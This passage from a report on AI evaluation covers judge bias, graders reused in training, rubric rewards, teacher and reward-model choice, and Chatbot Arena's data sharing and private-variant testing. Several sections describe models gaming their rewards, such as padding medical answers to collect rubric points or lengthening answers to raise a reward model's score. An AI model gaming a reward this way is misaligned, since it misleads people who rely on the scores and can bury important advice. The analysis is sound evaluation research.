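Li and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. When one of the two answers came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model more often than it wrongly preferred the other, by 17.8 percentage points. Changing GPT-4's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

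The effect on public rankings is less clear. Vicuna models ranked on average only 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. A difference that small could have many causes.

### Training answers that a model revises until they pass

Some developers also use the grader's feedback to revise the training answers. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) describes this method at the company Baseten, which built an evaluation with each of four customers. A model drafts an answer, and the grader marks it and explains what is wrong. The model revises the answer until it passes. Only passing answers enter the training data, and the same evaluation later scores the trained models.

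O'Neill and colleagues concede that this judge is not independent of the training. They treat its score as a measure of how well a model fits the task as the customer specified it, and they still use it to compare training settings, for several reasons. Because a single evaluator approved every answer in the training data, the data contain few contradictions, and a difference between two runs should come from the setting that changed. The customers had validated the criteria. The judge also ranked models sensibly, giving higher scores to larger models and to those with lower validation loss (better predictions of held-out answers).

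Using the same data for every run is a good defence when comparing learning rates, for example. Every run has the same chance to learn the evaluator's quirks, so much of the score inflation should cancel out, as it does when evaluators give every model equal practice before a test.

The models' scores before fine-tuning are the best evidence that the judge measures something real. Within each model family, larger models nearly always scored higher on all four tasks, and none of them had yet trained on answers the judge had approved.

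The agreement with validation loss is weaker support because the held-out answers had also gone through the evaluator. Lower loss did go with higher judged quality, with rank correlations ranging from −0.38 to −0.88 for different models and training methods. But a low loss means that a model is good at predicting answers the evaluator would pass, so both measures could miss the same fault in the evaluation.

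The judge is least useful when a setting affects something the judge does not score. O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one, two, four or eight passes through the data. The judged score held steady or rose through eight passes, so it gave no reason to stop early. But accuracy on IFEval, a separate test of following explicit instructions, fell with more passes in about half the cases. For one model trained on the support task, it dropped from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

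A comparison of two training algorithms, AdamW and Muon, had a similar result. The judges' scores for models trained with each differed by only 0.015 on average, but the Muon models scored 0.09 higher on IFEval. Models trained for one customer also got worse at the other customers' tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44 on those judges' scales.

None of this proves that the scores on the customers' own tasks were too high. IFEval tests a different ability, which a customer with one fixed task may not need. A better check would be to have the customer's experts compare answers to new requests without seeing the evaluator's marks. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to use those marks to choose between similar training runs, but they are poor evidence of how good the chosen model is.

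### Three rounds of feedback on heart recordings

Repeating the loop gives a model more chances to adapt to its evaluation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, repeated it three times while training a general model to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Each round worked as follows:

1. Test the model on 3,000 feedback questions and record which heart conditions, question types and difficulty levels cause the most errors.
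2. Write new training questions about those weaknesses, some of them using real ECGs edited to show a particular feature.
3. Train three copies of the model, each with a different selection of 10,000 new questions, along with the earlier training data.
4. Keep the copy that does best on a separate selection set.

Errors on the feedback questions determined what the new questions covered, although the feedback questions did not supply training answers. Wang and colleagues tracked progress with seven external benchmarks, averaging accuracy on four and F1 on three. F1 combines the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct with the share of actual conditions it finds.

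| Round | Feedback error | Fall in error (points) | External score | External gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.63% | | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 32.77% | 6.86 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.77% | 6.00 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.33% | 5.44 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The feedback error fell by a similar amount each round, but the external gains almost vanished. In the third round, four of the seven external scores went down. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on a feedback set is not enough to judge progress elsewhere.

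One possible cause is that the model increasingly learned things that help only on questions like those in the feedback set. Ordinary diminishing returns could also produce much of this pattern. Two multiple-choice benchmarks account for more than half of the first external gain, with one rising from 30.91% to 61.68% in a single round. The model may have learned how to handle multiple-choice questions, a gain it could make only once. Each batch of 10,000 questions also made up a smaller share of the training data than the one before.

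The last gain, 0.38 points in the third round, is too small to interpret by itself. The external score had a standard deviation of 1.40 points in the first round, so a true gain of one or two points could easily have appeared this small. On LUDB, an ECG dataset outside the seven benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.00 points in the second round and 3.96 in the third.

Other figures in the paper make the pattern harder to trust. Three repeated training runs averaged 33.40, 35.26 and 37.82 after successive rounds, so their third-round gain was larger than their second. They started from the same 30.15 as the main run but were almost ten points below it after one round. Wang and colleagues used development scores to choose between the first three copies. Their table of those scores lists 30.15 for the starting model and 43.22 for the winner, which are exactly the external scores. This may be a labelling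 mistake, but it raises doubt about whether they kept the external benchmarks out of selection.

Two simpler versions of the loop fit the more worrying explanation better, because their external scores fell by 1.80 and 1.05 points in the third round. Diminishing returns would normally flatten a score, not lower it, though random variation could explain drops of this size.

A second set of feedback-style questions, not used to plan the training, would help separate the explanations. If errors fell as quickly on this set as on the original, the model had learned to answer such questions in general, and the external benchmarks probably required other skills. If errors fell more slowly, the loop had fitted the model to the original 3,000 questions.

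### Benchmark rubrics as rewards

Rubrics let developers apply reinforcement learning to answers that no program can mark as right or wrong. For HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with points for helpful content and deductions for harmful content. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points become a score. A developer can use the same points as a reward in training.

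This reward contains more information than a preference between two answers, and a doctor can read the criteria and object to them. But a rubric covers only some of the qualities of a good answer. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain awards points for telling the person to call an ambulance, asking how long the pain has lasted and mentioning several possible causes. If few criteria penalise length, a model trained on many such rubrics could learn to include every question and warning that might earn a point. Its score would rise, but a frightened reader might take longer to find the advice to call an ambulance.

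The meaning of a later HealthBench score depends on which rubrics the developer used in training. Training on the benchmark's own conversations and criteria is test leakage, even if the model never sees a finished answer, because the rewards reveal the marking rules. Writing new rubrics in the same style for other conversations is benchmark-targeted training. The model may then give better medical answers, but it may also learn to satisfy the judge's reading of common criteria. To check whether the answers are better, doctors could compare whole answers from the old and new models without using the rubric.

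### Keeping a grader frozen and outside training

One proposed safeguard is a separate grader that never supplies training scores and does not change between model versions. Yang and colleagues argue that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. They recommend evaluating the accuracy of the feedback, the quality of the training tasks and the model's ability. A frozen external grader can help with these evaluations because it applies the same standard throughout. Raychev and colleagues could see their story writer decline from 803 to 501 because the gold evaluator stayed fixed and took no part in the writer's training.

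Gao and colleagues' calculation suggests that the grader used for training should learn from fresh human labels as the model's answers change. But if a team updated the external grader in the same way, a change in the reported score could come from either the model or the grader.

Freezing a grader does not make it independent. If it comes from the same family as the training judge, or from the model that wrote the training answers, it may reward the same style. It also loses some independence if a team uses it to decide which version to release. Raychev and colleagues usually had 47 snapshots of each writing model, and the highest of 47 ratings is likely to be slightly too high by chance. They also reported the average of the top five, which only partly corrects this.

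A frozen grader can also become outdated. The 79% agreement between Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator and Reddit votes applies to stories written by people, and it may be lower for stories that a model writes after long training. A team can check by asking people to rate a sample of the current model's answers. If the grader's scores no longer match those ratings well enough, the team can replace the grader and rescore the older models with the new one, so that versions remain comparable.

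## Teacher, parent and reward models chosen by benchmark rank

Developers often pick from the models near the top of a benchmark when they need a teacher model to write training answers, a parent model to build on, or a reward model to score answers. The benchmark measures how well a model answers questions or, for a reward model, how often it picks the better answer. Even an accurate rank may be poor evidence of how well the chosen model will help improve a different model.

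### Teachers that write the training answers

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 instructions. They trained five small base models, the students, on each set of answers and averaged the students' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which GPT models judge. In several model families, a larger, stronger model made a worse teacher than a smaller one. The table gives the students' averages (in %) for two such pairs of teachers.

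| Student | Gemma 2 9B as teacher | Gemma 2 27B as teacher | Llama 3.1 70B as teacher | Llama 3.1 405B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

In both pairs, the smaller teacher was better for four of the five students. The Llama differences could be chance, because training one student on four random samples of the same data gave averages from 12.5 to 13.4. Three of the Gemma differences are more convincing, at well over a point. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in its family, was one of the two best teachers overall, so size was not a handicap in general.

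Xu and colleagues suggest that a teacher's answers must suit the student, as a college textbook may be too hard for a primary-school pupil. The Gemma 2 2B student did best with answers from the finished chat model that Google had made from the same base, averaging 12.9. To predict which teacher would work best without training any students, they proposed this score:

CAR = r / (1 + βL)

Here r is the average score a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and L is the student's average loss on them before training, which is high when the student predicts the answers poorly. With β set to 3, the ranking by the combined score had an average correlation of 0.89 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.87 for r alone. With a smaller reward model, adjusting for the student slightly lowered the average correlation, from 0.804 to 0.798. These results suggest that grading a teacher's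 answers helps predict how well its students will do, but they give little support to adjusting for the student.

However, the students' results also came from model judges. In a separate comparison on other instructions, a student of GPT-4 averaged 5.7, against 14.9 for a student of Gemma 2 9B. Xu and colleagues think the judges may have scored GPT-4's student lower because GPT-4 wrote shorter answers. Some teachers may therefore look good because they pass on a style that the judges score highly.

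In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by testing students on maths, code and science questions with checkable answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 worked answers from each of three teachers. The table shows the results for training on maths questions. The overall figures average eight benchmarks, three of them in maths.

| Teacher | Teacher, overall | Teacher, maths | Student, overall | Student, maths |
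|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 88.1 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 72.8 | 89.2 | 44.2 | 71.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 51.7 | 85.4 | 30.6 | 49.0 |

When Guha and colleagues compared three teacher models, a teacher's rank in the relevant subject was a better guide to its students' performance than its overall rank, although three teachers are too few to establish a rule. They conclude that a weaker model can be a better teacher, because QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 overall but produced better students. But QwQ was slightly ahead of R1 in maths, and the three teachers ranked in the same order by their own maths scores as by their students' maths scores. The same was true of code scores when the students trained on coding questions.

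The size of the differences was much harder to predict. QwQ led by about one point in maths, but its student led by nearly seven. Phi-4 was less than three points behind R1, but its student was almost 16 points behind R1's. Scores for final answers do not measure how easily a smaller model can learn from the reasoning behind those answers.

A student model can outscore its teacher. In one test, the teacher, R1, correctly classified 74% of US Supreme Court opinions as liberal or conservative. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 82% after training only on the R1 answers that agreed with the majority of five attempts.

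### Teachers that turn books into lessons

The task in Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), *DataPrep-Bench*, is closer to writing a textbook's exercises. Models received books and other long documents in six fields and wrote questions and answers from them. The researchers trained two students on this material together with Dolly-15k, a general collection of instructions and answers, and compared them with students trained on Dolly-15k alone. These are the average scores on finance benchmarks:

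| Source of the finance lessons | Qwen2.5-7B as student | Llama-3.1-8B as student |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dolly-15k only) | 57.8 | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single prompt | 44.4 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent | 41.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.2, working as an agent | 43.2 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.3-codex, working as an agent | 59.3 | 30.3 |
| DataFlow-Skill, a pipeline that GPT-4o assembled | 64.8 | 36.5 |

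The finance training data Claude produced as an agent lowered one student model's score by 16 points and raised the other's by 14, so no single number could describe Claude's value as a finance teacher. The best data for both students came from a pipeline that GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, had built from processing steps. How a model produced the data could matter as much as which model it was. In medicine, the data Claude produced from a single prompt lowered Qwen's average from 36.3 to 29.6, while the data it produced as an agent raised the average to 40.5.

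Every source of lessons lowered both student models' average science scores. Part of the loss probably came from answer format. On a four-option science test, Llama fell from 25.3% with Dolly-15k alone to 5.6% with one set of lessons. Random guessing would score 25%, so Llama must often have failed to produce an answer the grader could use. The methods also produced different amounts of data, which makes the quality of their lessons harder to compare.

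Liang and colleagues then tested whether good training data could be identified in advance. They calculated 18 measures of quality or diversity, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier's score, for 8 to 14 public datasets in each field. They trained three base models on each dataset and checked how closely each measure tracked the results. Most measures predicted the results in some fields but not others, and some correlated with the results in the wrong direction for particular fields and base models.

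Their own measure did best in four of the six fields. It embeds texts and calculates the distance between a dataset's distribution and that of a trusted collection in the same field. Its average correlation with student results was 0.86 in maths, 0.77 in medicine and 0.72 in science, but the correlation was weak in finance and law. The high figures may overstate how well it can choose between similar datasets. Only three of the ten datasets in the maths pool were about maths, so a measure could do well there largely by separating maths datasets from the rest.

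### Parents on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Developers can also build a new model directly from an older one's parameters. From 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models with public parameters on a fixed set of benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Developers used the rankings to choose which models to fine-tune or merge. Merging combines the parameters of models with the same design, for example by averaging them. It needs no new training data and little computing power, so developers could quickly build new entries from the top-ranked models.

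A merged model can inherit the effects of leaked test questions even if the person who merged it never saw them. One of the leaderboard's benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. UltraFeedback, a popular post-training dataset of rated answers, included prompts from TruthfulQA. Developers who trained on UltraFeedback could therefore gain an unintended advantage on the leaderboard, and models merged from theirs could inherit some of it.

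Choosing parents by rank makes it more likely that a merged model's score is inflated by leaked questions. Suppose 100 models are equally good, but leaked questions have raised the scores of five of them by two points. If other differences are small, those five take the top places and become the parents of the next models. A merge can also combine real skills, so a high score for a merged model doesn't prove there was a leak. Testing the parents and the merged model on questions written after their release would help to distinguish real skill from the effect of leaked questions.

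Hugging Face rebuilt the leaderboard in June 2024 with harder benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, after scores bunched together and signs of contamination appeared. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025. The new benchmarks removed the direct reward for memorising the old ones, but existing models kept what they had already inherited.

### Reward models in two different jobs

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models, with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, maths, safety and other areas. The model usually has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues also checked how well benchmark scores predicted success in two common uses of reward models.

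In a test of best-of-n selection, the open model Tulu 3 8B generated 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

The researchers also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Its last two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

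| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, two preference datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, Skywork preference data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Tulu, high learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

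The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score was also the best at picking answers, but training with it improved Tulu by only 0.4 points. Another reward model, which scored 17 points lower on the benchmark, produced the best result after training. Excluding the three weakest reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and result after training was about −0.7 across the other 14. This group was deliberately varied, and the correlation wouldn't necessarily hold for other reward models.

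Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the training run. Results dropped when the reward model came from a different base model than the model being trained, or had been trained on prompts unlike those used in the run. Among well-matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Benchmark scores could help identify a bad reward model but not choose between adequate ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-ranking reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

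Other researchers have found similar problems in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model stands in for human judgement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results when used in training. In *R-Align* (2026), two model judges had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily during training with either judge, but with one of them the trained model's performance on independent tests collapsed.

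*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Larger reward models led to better results on Arena-Hard. A higher RewardBench score did not always do so, and it mattered less than how well the reward model resisted exploitation.

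### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy records only whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. Best-of-n needs only the order, because it keeps the top answer whether that answer wins by a little or a lot. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this using the variance of the rewards:

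variance = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two answers that the model in training writes independently to the same prompt, and r is the reward. The variance is low if the model's likely answers get almost the same reward, even when the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved that, with other factors fixed, the time needed to improve quality by a given amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3).

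Suppose a model writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, but their reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.16, so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the first. Multiplying the first reward model's scores by a constant greater than 1 would increase their variance, so researchers need to put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

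Razin and colleagues also proved, for a simplified kind of model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The less accurate one may misjudge many answers that the student almost never writes but give clearly different scores to the likely ones. A reward model can also work well for one student and badly for another, because different students write different answers. This is consistent with the mismatches that Malik and colleagues observed, although they did not show that low reward variance caused them.

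The theory assumes that each training update is calculated exactly, whereas real training estimates updates from samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization also rescales the rewards within each group, which enlarges small differences but may enlarge random ones too. Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions held in experiments with this method and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

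Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes hardly matter and others help. In the paper's simplest case, training pushes an answer by its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward.

Suppose a model writes a correct solution 1% of the time and a partly correct one 30% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and gets 0 for all other answers. The average reward is 0.16, so the push is about 0.008 towards the correct solution and 0.102 towards the partly correct one. Training would mostly teach the model to write partly correct solutions. If the reward model mistakenly gave those solutions 0, the average would fall to 0.01, and the push would be about 0.010 towards the correct solution and slightly away from the partly correct one.

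Shang and colleagues used this idea to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Testing a teacher by its students

A benchmark score can be valid for ranking models by how well they answer similar questions but not for ranking them as teachers. A developer choosing a teacher needs to know how much a particular student improves when trained on that teacher's data, as measured by tests that played no part in the choice.

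A small trial can provide some evidence of which model is the better teacher. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on a system that solves maths problems with the help of code, compared two possible teachers by training Qwen3-8B-Base separately on solutions from each. The model trained on DeepSeek-V3's solutions scored 60.5% on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, and 53.3% on AIME 2025. The model trained on Qwen3-235B's solutions scored 59.3% and 51.7%. *AgentMath* chose DeepSeek-V3, but each edition of AIME has only 30 questions, so differences this small are weak evidence that DeepSeek-V3 was the better teacher.

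Choosing a teacher by trial also means selecting on the students' test scores. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments and chose each step of their method, including the teacher, by average score on the same eight benchmarks. They kept four other tests aside until the end. Their final 7-billion-parameter model clearly outscored DeepSeek's model of the same size on three of these: two maths competitions and a later set of coding problems, all similar to tests that had guided the choices. On the fourth, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, it scored 10.2% against 12.4% for DeepSeek's model. Both scores are too low for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign that the gains extended to this broader test.

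## Chatbot Arena: votes that rank models and also train them

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to the company Arena, formerly LMArena. Developers cannot simply memorise the test, because visitors keep asking new things. But the prompts go to the developers' own models, so developers can collect them for training.

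### How votes become a ranking

A plain win rate would be too high for a model that mostly faced weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength, β. The probability that voters prefer model i to model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then puts them on a more readable scale:

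Arena Score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · β

Suppose one model scores 1300 and another 1200. The 100-point gap is a difference of about 0.576 in β, so the stronger model should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.576)), or 64%, of their contests. A model with a 17-point lead should win only about 52%.

The method can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the score of a model facing equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000, so the order of models with similar scores can easily be due to chance.

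### Who receives the prompts

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for a sample. The policy Singh and colleagues describe allowed the developer 20% of the data from its models' contests, including the votes. Arena also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers "to help them improve their models", according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's rules as of April 2026.

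Developers can train on these conversations directly or use the votes to train a reward model. They can also use the prompts as a guide when choosing other training data or writing synthetic examples. Outsiders rarely know which of these a developer does.

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million contests and 243 public models from 42 developers. They estimated each developer's share of the data from its models' share of contests:

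| Developers or models | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The groups overlap because Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The four companies' combined share was 68 times that of a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford, Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI.

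Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the sampled contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Each daily sample contained only 100 to about 200 contests, so chance probably exaggerated the highest figures somewhat. Testing more models also brought in more data. When the AI company Cohere went from testing one private variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

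Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its commercial rivals. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies happen to have many of them. It also disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models and puts their share at 40.9%. Most of that difference comes from how models are labeled, because Singh and colleagues' two open categories add up to 38.6%.

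### Twenty-seven private variants and two identical models

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To count them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

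Models can be wrong about who made them, so some of these attributions may be mistaken. The sampling also took place while Meta was preparing Llama 4, which may make Meta look unusual for a practice that other companies followed at other times.

A developer can submit many variants, publish the one that scores highest and withdraw the rest. As with the best of several training runs, chance tends to make the winning score too high. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

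LMArena correctly replies that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points and the margins overlap. But a developer can exploit this noise by choosing the higher score, which in this case was listed four places above the lower one. The margins for the two versions of the larger model also overlap slightly, so chance may explain part of that gap too.

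### How much a developer gains by choosing the best variant

The main dispute was about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues approximate the gain from picking the highest of N scores as

gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) · √(2 ln N)

σ_true measures how much the variants really differ in their appeal to voters, and σ_noise is the error caused by having a limited number of votes. The last factor overstates the gain somewhat. For N = 50 it is 2.80, but the highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies on average only 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Using 2.25, with 3,000 votes for each variant, gives these figures:

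| Variants tested | Average gain in score | Part due to chance | Part that new votes would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 identical models | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 different models, σ_true = 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points for identical models. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its statisticians had objected to a simulation that showed a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, arguing that the result depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen. The paper's main text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still gives 100 points for 10.

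LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain due to chance. It also argues that any other gain is a real improvement, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In the table's second row, voters really would prefer the chosen variant. But the value of 20 is only an illustration, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differed.

Even a real improvement can make a comparison between companies misleading. A company that tests 50 variants may outrank a rival that submits only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. LMArena says that a policy it published in March 2024 let every developer test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also says that Cohere tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Cohere submitted at least four of those for the study itself. Singh and colleagues believe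 that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once.

### Scores of models that voters no longer see

Retiring models creates another problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer contests over about seven weeks in spring 2025, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Old votes on retired models still count, but visitors now ask different things. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If Arena retired a model before that change, and the model was especially good at Russian, its score would stay too low.

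The researchers simulated four models whose strengths differed sharply between two kinds of task. Retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed produced a completely different ranking from keeping all four. Because the researchers chose those strengths, the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it distorted Arena's.

### Training a model on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether access to Arena data would help a developer. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on equally large sets of instructions and answers. Arena conversations made up none of the first set, 30% of the second and 70% of the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

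They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

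The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. The researchers did not try to find the best settings, and they think some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data as they used. A company that trains on all of it might therefore gain more.

LMArena objects that the experiment used a model judge's verdicts on a fixed set of questions rather than live votes. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation was measured across a range of existing models, and the agreement could be weaker for a model trained on Arena conversations. On Arena's scale, raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would be a gain of about 205 points, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a gain that large in the live ranking.

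The MMLU results are also weaker evidence of score inflation than they first appear. The gain on Arena-Hard did not extend to MMLU's academic multiple-choice questions, but a model can become much better at answering ordinary requests without learning more law or chemistry. If the Arena data included answers from stronger models, the copies may also have learned to write better answers in general. A better audit test would use open-ended requests from people who do not visit Arena and have other people judge the answers blind.

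The experiment shows that training on Arena conversations helps a model answer Arena-like questions. A developer with more of these conversations has an advantage on Arena, whether its model has improved generally or only for Arena's users.

### Why new prompts did not prevent fitting

Many of the prompts were repeats. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeats within each month cut the number of prompts by an average of 20%, and by 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% if very similar wording is counted. Riddles such as how many r's are in "strawberry" are popular with visitors, and a model can learn the answers.

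Arena says about 80% of its daily queries are new. That is compatible with these results, but the figure depends on how different a query must be to count as new. Cohere's sample may also differ from the rest of Arena, because 62% of the sample came from its multilingual Aya models.

Repeated prompts alone probably cannot explain why training on Arena data helped so much. A model can also learn what Arena's visitors tend to ask about and which answers they prefer. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. A developer with last month's data can prepare a model for these patterns even if every question next month is different.

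A model can also learn from old votes what voters like, such as headings or a friendly tone. New questions do not change these tastes as long as the same kind of people vote.

Training on past Arena prompts is mostly benchmark-targeted training, but it becomes test leakage when the same prompts return. New questions make Arena harder to memorise than a fixed public test. A model cannot win a vote on an unfamiliar question by reproducing a published answer, and one that has learned only a few popular riddles will lose most of its contests.

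### Llama 4 Maverick and the changes to Arena's rules

The clearest failure came in early April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place. This puzzled users who had tried it and found it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the version on Arena, which Meta had described as "optimized for conversationality", was not quite the one users could get.

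Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version of Maverick to the site. It said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes may have been a fair measure of how much visitors liked the experimental version, but they were poor evidence about the one Meta had released.

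Under Arena's rules of April 2026, a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. LMArena had first proposed this label only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, with 2,000 new votes required to remove it.

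These changes deal well with chance and with switched models. They omit two of Singh and colleagues' main recommendations: publishing the score of every private variant and setting a strict limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they do not want. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the rules, keeps these provisions and the sharing of conversation data.

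Arena also adjusts for style, a change it introduced before this dispute. "Style control" adds terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text:

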